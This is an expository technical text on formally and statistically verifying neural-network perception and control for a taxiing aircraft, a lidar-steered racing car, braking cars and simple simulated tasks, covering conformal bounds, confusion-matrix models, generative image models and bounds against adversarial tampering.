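Suppose an error bound covers 99.7% of camera frames, the level Lin and colleagues used to compare steering gains for the taxiing aircraft. If frames fall outside the bound independently, the probability that a run of n frames contains at least one such frame is 1 − 0.997ⁿ. This is 5.8% for 20 frames and 45% for 200 frames, the length of a 20 s run at ten frames a second.

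Real errors cluster, because whatever confuses the network in one frame is usually still in view in the next. If the bad frames came in stretches of 20, only about 3.3% of 200-frame runs would contain any. But those runs would be more dangerous. With the aircraft's original gains, a heading error of 0.3 radians (17°) turns the aircraft by less than a degree if it lasts one frame, and by about 10° if it lasts twenty. (However the errors cluster, no more than 60% of runs can contain a bad frame, since the average run contains 0.6 of them.)

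None of these percentages measures the chance of an accident. Once the error in a frame exceeds the bound, the proof no longer covers that run, but the aircraft may still have plenty of room on either side, or the error may even steer it back towards the centreline.

The aircraft's camera can also produce errors in both offset and heading. If a designer sets a separate bound to cover 99.7% of each quantity's errors, both errors may lie within their bounds in as few as 99.4% of frames. This share reaches 99.7% only if large offset and heading errors always occur together. If they are independent, about 70% of 200-frame runs contain at least one frame outside the bounds, compared with 45% for a single quantity. The designer can avoid this drop in coverage by dividing each error by its typical size and setting one bound on the larger of the two results.

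### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction computes a bound from past errors without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution or how the network works. Suppose a designer records 19 taxiing runs and notes the largest offset error in each. The three largest of these errors are 2.1 m, 2.4 m and 3.2 m. If a twentieth run takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of ranking among the lowest 18, in which case it is no larger than the 18th smallest recorded error, 2.4 m.

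For K recorded errors and an allowed failure probability δ, Lindemann and colleagues use the p-th smallest error as the bound, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 19 runs and δ = 5%, p is 19 and the bound is the largest recorded error, 3.2 m. With δ = 1%, p is 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the method gives no finite bound. A finite bound at δ = 1% needs at least 99 runs.

Each number in this example is the largest error in a whole run, so the bound covers whole runs, however the errors cluster within them. A designer with only a single-frame bound could add up the chances of failure over 200 frames, but would then need 99.975% coverage per frame to reach 95% per run.

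The 90% is also an average over the samples the designer might have collected. With 19 runs per sample, about one sample in twelve gives a bound that covers less than 80% of future runs. With 1,999 runs, the true coverage would almost always lie between 88% and 92%.

The ranking argument holds only if the new run is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the 20 runs is equally likely. If the designer records the sample by day and the aircraft taxis at night, the new run is more likely to rank last, and the 90% guarantee no longer applies.

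The steering gains are part of these conditions. Different gains take the aircraft through different states, so the camera takes different pictures and makes different errors. A per-run bound measured with one pair of gains is therefore not valid for another pair, and choosing a controller by such bounds requires separate runs for each candidate. Picking the candidate with the best bound also favours those whose sampled runs happened to go well, so the chosen controller needs a fresh set of runs afterwards.

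### Bounds that vary with the state

Waite and colleagues let the bound vary with the state by dividing the states into regions and computing a separate bound for each. They test this on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to reach the top of a hill, and haven't applied it to taxiing. A neural network estimates the car's position from a grey-scale image, while the controller receives the true speed.

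Conformal prediction sets each region's error bound from the largest error recorded there in each run. For the bounds to hold in all M regions at once with 95% probability, each may fail with a probability of at most 5%/M. With 1,500 runs, a single bound for all states can fall below the 74 largest recorded errors, but each of seven regional bounds can fall below only nine. With more regions, the bounds can follow the errors more closely, but each must also cover rarer errors.

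Waite and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs with a type of image blur absent from the network's training data. They set aside half of the runs for testing. They used 500 of the others to place the regions and the remaining 1,500 to compute the bounds, so that the choice of regions couldn't bias the bounds. They then computed the sets of states the car could reach over 90 steps and compared the largest of these sets.

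| Error bounds | Size of the largest reachable set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One bound for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| A different bound at each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Seven regions of equal width | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven regions placed by a search program | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

The placement of the regions matters as much as their number. Seven equal regions barely improved on bounds that vary with time, and five equal regions (0.520) did worse than four (0.230). The best search gave extra weight to errors early in a run, because they have longer to grow.

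Since the bounds come from runs with one controller, the 95% guarantee applies only to that controller. Waite and colleagues leave using data from other controllers to future work.

### Computing a probability of leaving the taxiway

With conformal bounds, the analysis still assumes the worst error within the bound at every step. One can instead use the frequency of each error to compute how often the aircraft fails. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system whose camera network is called TaxiNet. The aircraft fails if it gets more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35° away from it.

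They divide the offset into five bands and the heading into three, which gives 15 states. From 11,108 labelled images, they build a *confusion matrix*, which counts how often the network outputs each band for each true band. When the aircraft points straight ahead, for example, TaxiNet is correct in 67.5% of images, but outputs a heading to the left in 30.4% and to the right in 2.1%. The controller turns each output into a command to go left, right or straight, and a simple motion model gives the next state. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. The program PRISM then computes the probability of failure.

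The effect of the first two commands can be worked out by hand from the published counts. An aircraft that is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead receives the correct command, straight on, 61% of the time. It is told to turn right 27% of the time, which puts it to the right of the centreline and pointing right. A second right turn from there would take it past the 35° limit, and the probability of that command is 3.7%. The probability of failing this way within two commands is the product, about 1%. The model is coarse, because one turn moves the aircraft a whole band, or 3.2 m on average.

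This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a shadow causes the first wrong turn and stays in view, the probability of a second may be much higher than 3.7%. The same assumption affects a check that Păsăreanu and colleagues add to reject doubtful images. The check rejects 17.9% of images. After each rejection the aircraft takes another picture, and it aborts after a set number of rejections in a row. If the images were independent, three rejections in a row would have a probability of only 0.6%. But a picture taken a moment later in the same glare will probably be rejected too, so the aircraft may abort more often than the model predicts.

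The counts are uncertain. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the failure probability, but only up to four steps, because longer runs exceeded a two-hour limit. They also left out mistakes that never occurred in the data. For example, TaxiNet classified none of the 629 images taken from the far right as left, but a true rate of almost 0.5% for this mistake could still produce that result.

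This approach has an advantage over per-run bounds for choosing controllers. The confusion matrix describes the network's reports from each true state, so the designer can keep it and change only the controller's rules. PRISM needs less than 0.1 s to analyse 30 steps, so checking 900 sets of rules would take about a minute and a half. The matrix remains an approximation, because the aircraft may spend its time in a different part of each band under a new controller.

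### An average over day and night

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits the TaxiNet images by lighting. The network estimated the heading band correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The paper builds a separate model for each condition and computes the highest probability of failure over 40 steps, with a possible change of lighting halfway. The table gives results for two starting conditions, each of which the aircraft meets with at least 90% probability.

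| Lighting | Starts on the centreline, pointing straight | Starts at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% | 39.9% |

The single model treats the lighting as changing at random from one step to the next. Its figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for the dark.

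The contrast is even larger than the table shows, because the analysis assigns the remaining 10% of starts to the most dangerous state. The far-right column implies that this state fails at least 21.5% of the time in bright light, which accounts for more than two of the three percentage points in the first column. An aircraft that is certain to start on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, therefore fails in at most about 1% of runs in bright light and, by the same reasoning, at least 50% in the dark.

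If the designer doesn't know the order in which conditions will occur, Watson and colleagues offer a looser bound. They look for a set of starting states from which the aircraft has a failure probability of at most ε on any stretch, bright or dark. Aircraft that don't fail must also end the stretch in that set. For k stretches in any order, the probability of failure is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 2%, ten stretches give at most about 18%. The bound covers any mixture of the sampled conditions, but it doesn't cover snow if the data include no images of the taxiway in snow.

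### When the probabilities are uncertain

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) replace each estimated probability with a range. Their example is a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and count how often the detector finds it in each.

Suppose the detector succeeds in 90 out of 100 images in a bin. A 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 82% to 95%. This interval is for the average over the bin, but the detector is usually better at the near end. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen the interval by the curve's change across the bin. If the curve changes by four percentage points, the range becomes 78% to 99%. The difference matters when a failure requires several misses in a row. If the images are independent,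 the probability of three straight misses is 0.1% at a success rate of 90% and 1% at 78%.

The method was tested in the driving simulator CARLA with a detector called YOLO11. The perception model was built from 181,000 images, collected over 500 approaches at 6 m/s. In 500 runs of the braking system, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, the car crashed 330 times, which puts the true probability of a crash between 62% and 70% with 95% confidence. When the model used single estimates instead of ranges, its result never contained the true safety probability at any bin width. With the full method, the computed range contained the whole confidence interval at every bin width, though wide bins gave wide ranges.

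The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much across each bin as the detector's true success rate does. The confidence intervals also treat the images as independent, although the 181,000 images come from only 500 approaches and are spaced about 60 cm apart. The intervals may therefore be too narrow, though the widening may have compensated for this in the test. A crash rate of two in three is useful for checking a method because crashes are easy to count, but the test is less informative about a braking system that crashes once in a million approaches.

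### A shield with no permitted action

A designer can also apply conformal prediction while the aircraft is moving. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, simulated the taxiing task with a small Turtlebot4 robot and collected 5,500 images. Their network outputs a set of possible states instead of one, and the set should contain the true state with 95%, 99% or 99.5% probability. A safety filter, which they call a shield, permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. An action is acceptable if the probability of failing within about five steps, assuming perfect perception and the best choices afterwards, is below a limit of 10%, 20% or 30%.

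Like the earlier filters, the shield may permit no action when the possible states require opposite actions. Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck, and their model ends the run when it happens.

The shield generally lowered the probability of failure compared with one that relied on a single estimate. At 95% coverage, the robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs. At higher coverage, the conformal sets grew, the robot got stuck much more often, and it completed fewer runs than it did without them. Failures fell at these levels partly because runs that ended early had less time to fail. Stopping may be acceptable for a taxiing aircraft, which can wait for a pilot to take over, but it would not be during a landing.

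Scarbro and colleagues prove a guarantee for whole runs only when perception is perfect, and leave the imperfect case to future work. Even the proven guarantee is weak over long runs. If every state has a permitted action, the probability of failure over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the limit on the probability of failure for a single action. With their strictest limit, 10%, the bound over 30 steps is 96%.

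The calibration images have the same weakness as the test images in the lane-keeping study, because they come from random positions rather than from the robot's runs. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield in place, recalibrating, and repeating the process.

### Which changes break which guarantee

A worst-case analysis can show that the aircraft is safe for every sequence of errors within a bound, while a statistical analysis can show that it is safe with a stated probability for errors drawn from a stated distribution. The two can be combined. If a conformal bound covers all the errors of a run with 95% probability, and the controller keeps the aircraft safe for every sequence of errors within that bound, the run is safe with at least 95% probability.

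TaxiNet shows why a designer might need the statistical claim. In the model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, the network sometimes outputs "on the centreline, pointing straight" in each of the 15 states. A worst-case analysis that allowed every observed mistake at every step would therefore include runs in which the network always gives this estimate. A controller that uses only the latest estimate would then give the same command whether the aircraft pointed left or right, and no single command is safe for both. Every such controller would fail the worst-case analysis, but the statistical analysis could still rank them.

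The worst-case claim is better suited to errors that persist, such as the mistaken painted strip. It doesn't assume that errors are independent or require an estimate of how often they occur. It can also support a requirement on the network. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, also applied to centreline tracking, that leaves out the network and computes which sequences of reports would keep the aircraft safe. Engineers can use the result to train the network or as a monitor during taxiing.

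The table shows how various changes affect the two claims.

| Change | Safe for every error within the bound | Safe with a stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Haze makes large errors more common, but none exceeds the bound | Still holds | The stated probability no longer applies |
| Markings at a new airport cause errors beyond the bound | Doesn't cover these runs | The stated probability no longer applies |
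| The aircraft taxis at night more often | Holds if the bound covers night-time errors | The designer can recompute it from separate day and night models |
| Engineers fit a new camera or move the old one | The bound needs new measurements | The distribution needs a new sample |
| The designer changes the steering gains | The designer repeats the verification with the same bound, if it covers the states the new gains can reach | A per-run bound needs new runs, but the designer can reuse a confusion matrix |
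| Rain makes the taxiway slippery | The motion model is wrong | The motion model is wrong |

The first row favours the worst-case claim, but the designer has to know that no error exceeds the bound. If the bound comes from images taken on clear days, the proof is still correct in haze, but the designer has no evidence that errors in haze stay within the bound. Both claims therefore need new images, but for the worst-case claim the designer only has to check that the new errors stay within the old bound, while for the statistical claim the designer has to estimate again how often each error occurs.

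## Verifying from raw sensor readings: a racing car and a camera-based controller

Error bounds and error frequencies both summarise a sensor's mistakes. A designer can instead model the sensor itself, so that a computer can work out which readings the controller would receive in each state and how it would respond. This needs no assumption about the size of the sensing error, and it also works for controllers that turn raw readings into commands without estimating the state. The new assumption is that the model can produce every reading the real sensor can produce. (A perception contract avoids modelling the sensor, but someone has to check the real sensor against it.)

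### A racing car that steers by lidar

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified neural networks that steer a small racing car around a square track of corridors. The car's lidar sends out 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart, and has a range of 5 m. Each network outputs a steering angle ten times a second. The throttle is constant, and the car reaches about 2.4 m/s.

Flat walls make the lidar easy to model. If a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the reading is d/cos φ. For a wall 75 cm away, a ray at 75° gives 2.90 m. Turning the car by one degree raises this to 3.10 m, while the same turn changes the reading of a perpendicular ray by a tenth of a millimetre. A small uncertainty in heading therefore causes a large uncertainty in some readings. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, so the analysis has to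 cover both possibilities, which can double the number of cases for each such ray.

Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 networks to steer using 21 of the rays. They trained six with DDPG, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous commands, and six with TD3, a more stable version of it. They used a program called Verisig to check whether a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip stays at least 30 cm from the walls for 7 s, enough time for one turn. They divided the strip into slices up to half a centimetre wide and analysed each slice separately.

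Seven networks passed. Verification ran out of time on four others, even with slices of 0.1 cm, and the program crashed on the remaining one. For the networks that passed, each slice took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. About a tenth of that time went into analysing the network, and the rest into analysing the car's motion and the lidar.

With 41 rays, the smaller of two networks passed in 98 of 100 slices, and the checks on the other two slices had not finished after 24 hours. Neither 61-ray network passed. In 2019, verification was therefore limited to about 40 of the 1,081 rays. Newer tools can verify controllers with thousands of inputs, but those inputs are camera pixels, not rays.

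### The same networks on a real track

Ivanov and colleagues then used each of the 12 networks to drive the car through a real corridor with the same dimensions as the modeled one. They ran each network ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered.

| Training algorithm and units per layer | Network | Verified in the model | Crashes in 10 runs, surfaces covered | Crashes in 10 runs, surfaces uncovered |
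|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 10 |
| DDPG, 64 | 2 | Yes | 1 | 8 |
| DDPG, 64 | 3 | No | 0 | 2 |
| DDPG, 128 | 1 | No | 0 | 2 |
| DDPG, 128 | 2 | No | 3 | 6 |
| DDPG, 128 | 3 | No | 1 | 10 |
| TD3, 64 | 1 | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| TD3, 64 | 2 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| TD3, 64 | 3 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| TD3, 128 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| TD3, 128 | 2 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| TD3, 128 | 3 | No (program crashed) | 1 | 1 |

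With the surfaces covered, the verified networks crashed in 6 of 70 runs (9%) and the unverified ones in 5 of 50 (10%). Ivanov and colleagues say that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting. Most runs were safe, which suggests that the model is fairly accurate. But a designer who accepted only verified networks would have gained almost no safety, because the unverified ones were about as safe.

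With the surfaces uncovered, the verified networks crashed in 33% of runs and the others in 42%. The training algorithm made a far larger difference, as TD3 networks crashed in 10% of runs and DDPG networks in 63%. Among the DDPG networks, the two verified ones crashed in 18 of 20 runs and the four others in 20 of 40. With so few networks, the verified ones may have crashed more often by chance, but the proof evidently did not protect the car from readings that the model left out.

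Reflections caused the missing readings. When a surface deflects a ray, the lidar receives no echo and reports open space, so a wall 1 m away can appear to be 5 m away. In the uncovered corridor, several rays often failed together. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by removing five of the 21 rays around the turn. Two DDPG networks were then safe in 24% and 51% of simulated runs, and in 0 and 4 out of ten runs on the real track. Two TD3 networks were safe in 75% and 83% of simulated runs, and each was safe in 9 out of ten real runs.

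A simple simulation with the right fault therefore ranked these networks better than a proof without it. However, Ivanov and colleagues chose the fault after examining the crashes, and a designer who had never driven the track might not have thought of it. Adding the fault to the proof would also take a lot of computation, because if any five of the 21 rays could fail, there would be 20,349 combinations for each scan. The team also couldn't train a network that coped with missing rays.

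The effort needed to verify a network may be more informative than whether it passes. All five verified TD3 networks passed with slices of 0.5 cm, while the two verified DDPG networks needed slices of 0.2 cm. Ivanov and colleagues interpret the need for thinner slices as a sign that a network is more sensitive to its inputs, which would make it more vulnerable to faults of any kind. But both networks that needed thinner slices were trained with DDPG, so this study's data can't separate the effect of slice width from that of the training algorithm.

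Counterexamples carry over to real machines more easily than proofs, because a collision requires only one realistic sequence of readings, while a proof of safety requires every real reading to fit the model. Amir and colleagues saw counterexamples carry over when they ran their rejected policies on a physical robot.

Formal modelling can also reveal mistakes before anyone builds a vehicle. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) presents a proof that a model of highway driving is free of collisions on trips of any length. When Prebet, Teuber and Platzer applied the model to a neural controller, they found that the written specification was inconsistent with the simulator supplied with it. They tried to fix this and still found numerous counterexamples.

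### Generating the images a camera would take

No formula like d/cos φ gives the camera's image of a runway, so *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to produce the images. This network is the generator in a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, and it turns the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two extra numbers, into an image. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from the training images, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as training images. The extra numbers account for differences between images taken at the same offset and heading, such as the position of the painted dashes.

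The aircraft and steering gains are the same as Chakraborty and Bansal's. The training data consist of 10,000 images from the X-Plane simulator, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. After training, Katz and colleagues replace the generator with a simpler copy and connect it to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, so existing verification tools can handle it.

They divide the offsets and headings into 16,384 cells and compute the range of steering commands the controller can give in each cell over all the generated images. They prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from any offset if its heading error is reasonably small. From offsets of up to 10 m and headings of up to 10° either way, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 s and stays there.

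The same gains failed Lin and colleagues' worst-case analysis at an error coverage of 0.997, but this proof allows only the errors that the network makes on generated images, and the perception networks may also differ. The generative model is thus less conservative, but it can miss real errors. All its training images come from a 200 m stretch that begins about 300 m down the runway, while Chakraborty and Bansal found the misleading painted strip at about 110 m. If both teams measured from the same end, the strip isn't in the training data and the generator is unlikely to produce it. Katz and colleagues also leave other weather and times of day to future work.

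To check the generator, Katz and colleagues find the generated image closest to each training image. This check revealed that an alternative generator had learned only views between the dashes, but it can't detect what is missing from the training images. The controller may also give different commands for a real image and a generated one close to it. The proof could cover the training images if it allowed for the remaining pixel differences, and Katz and colleagues propose this kind of combination as a next step.

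### A loose analysis can favour the worse controller

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, tighten the analysis of the taxiing aircraft. They follow the generator, controller and motion together for two steps before rounding the result up to whole cells. The region where the aircraft finally settles shrinks from 661 cells with the earlier method to 240. The computation takes about 3,955 hours, compared with 51 hours when they round after every step.

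Another case study is a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. A neural network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a generated 32 × 32 greyscale image. A grid of 10,000 cells covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s. The table compares three update rates for the braking command, with up to three steps analysed together.

| Commands per second | Cells with a simulated crash | Cells proved safe | Undecided cells |
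|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |

A designer who compared the areas proved safe would choose five commands per second, although that controller crashes from the most cells. It has an advantage in the analysis because fewer commands per second mean fewer rounding steps. Rounding error adds up from step to step, as the error from the boxes did in the rover study's comparison with NNV. Each cell is 60 cm long, and a slow car moves only a few centimetres in a twentieth of a second, so repeated rounding can move the car to the obstacle in the analysis even when the real car would have stopped.

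In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) later classified every cell as safe or unsafe for the controller with 20 commands per second. They combined several methods, including one that works backwards from the collision, and found 6,536 safe cells and 3,464 unsafe ones. With five commands per second, at most 6,383 cells can be safe, because simulated runs from the other 3,617 crashed. The better analysis thus reverses the earlier ranking and puts the controller with 20 commands per second ahead. It took 1,043 hours of graphics-card time, while Cai and colleagues report 374 hours for their three-step analysis.

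Cai and colleagues had already found all but one of the unsafe cells through random testing, with 5,000 simulated runs per cell. The car has only two state variables, and the generator's extra inputs vary very little, so there is less for sampling to miss than in the rover study. The proof mainly confirmed that the other cells are safe in the model.

A generator's extra numbers have no definite physical meaning, so it is unclear which conditions such a proof covers. For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues use a different generator whose only extra input is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. A proof then covers every sun height in that range, as the generator depicts it. The analysis also lets the sun jump between one image and the next, which cannot happen in reality. After 550 hours, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes from 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825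 were still unanalysed.

These results are for a simple perception network that misjudges distance by 38 cm on average. A more complex network is off by only 17 cm, but Akinwande and colleagues could verify just 10 cells with it within ten hours, compared with 120 for the simple network. Choosing the network that is easier to verify could therefore mean accepting larger sensing errors. The generator was also trained on simulated images, and the researchers acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera.

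### Bounding every pixel as objects move

If the scene is simple enough, the designer can calculate the images instead of learning them. Suppose a white block one pixel wide slides across a black background. When it has moved a fraction s of the way from one pixel to the next, the first pixel has brightness 1 − s and the second has brightness s. If s is between 0.4 and 0.6, both brightnesses are in that range too, but their sum is always 1. An analysis that bounded each pixel's brightness separately would allow sums from 0.8 to 1.2, and so include images that the block can't produce.

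*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) extends this idea to scenes with several moving parts. Its method bounds each pixel by linear functions of each part's position or angle, combines the parts into one image, and carries the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. The linear functions preserve much of the relationship between pixels.

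The tests covered three simulated tasks: a pole balanced on a cart, a pendulum, and an arm with two links. The controllers received colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers. Bounding an image of that size took about 4 s for the pendulum, 17 s for the cart and 26 s for the arm, and the analysis repeats this at every time step. The computed sets of reachable states were useful for several steps but widened with time. For the arm, they widened fastest with the largest images, perhaps because the controller trained on those images behaved less predictably.

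For such scenes, the bounds contain every image the renderer can draw, while a learned generator may leave some out. But a runway has glare, shadows and worn paint, which are hard to describe as a few moving objects. Estornell and colleagues note that real-world use would need further guarantees about how simulation differs from reality.

### When someone tampers with the readings

Conformal bounds don't cover attacks, because an attacker chooses the most damaging reading, however rarely it occurs in ordinary data. A worst-case proof covers them only if the designer can show that an attacker can't push the sensing error past the bound assumed in the proof.

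*Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) derives the error bound from a limit on how much each pixel can change. Suppose a toy network estimates a position as 3 times one pixel's brightness minus 2 times another's. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.01, the estimate can change by at most 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05. A computer finds a similar bound for a real network, then calculates which states the system could reach if the estimate were wrong by up to that much at every step. The method assumes that the network is exact when nobody tampers with the image, or at least that its ordinary error has a known bound.

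They apply the second step to an electric motor whose speed and current must both stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Both estimates start at 0.45 and may be off by up to 0.05. All four controllers they test are stable, but only three pass for the next 15 steps. The fourth fails because the true speed and current may both already be 0.5, in which case its first command makes the current rise at about 0.49 per second and immediately leave the safe range.

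Wang and colleagues also find that the first controller is safe with an error bound of 0.05 but not with 0.1. The result at 0.1 is weak evidence about the controller, because an estimate of 0.45 that may be wrong by 0.1 allows a true value of 0.55, which is outside the safe range before the controller has acted.

They test the first step on networks that classify handwritten digits as odd or even. For one network, whose output runs from 0 (even) to 1 (odd), changing every pixel by up to 0.01 could shift the output by at most 0.29 in the worst of 100 images. The motor test didn't use these networks, so the two tests together don't verify a complete system. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) joins the two steps by combining certified limits on a network's predictions under attack with robust control.

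A limit of 0.01 per pixel covers faint tampering with the whole image, but real attacks often take other forms. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a specially designed patch on the road made vehicles leave their lane. Such a patch changes relatively few pixels, but by a large amount. The table shows which attacks each limit would cover if the proof succeeds.

| What the proof allows | Covered | Not covered |
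|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by up to 0.01 | Faint changes across the whole image | A sticker or a painted line |
| Pixels within one patch of limited size take any value | A sticker up to that size | A larger sticker, or several |
| Any image from the generator | Attacks that produce one of those images | New markings that the generator can't draw |
| Known objects move within a stated range | An object moved within that range | An added object |
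| Up to five lidar rays give any reading | False or missing readings on those rays | An attack on a sixth ray |

A larger limit covers more attacks, but fewer controllers will pass verification. If none does, the designer needs a second sensor that the attack doesn't affect.
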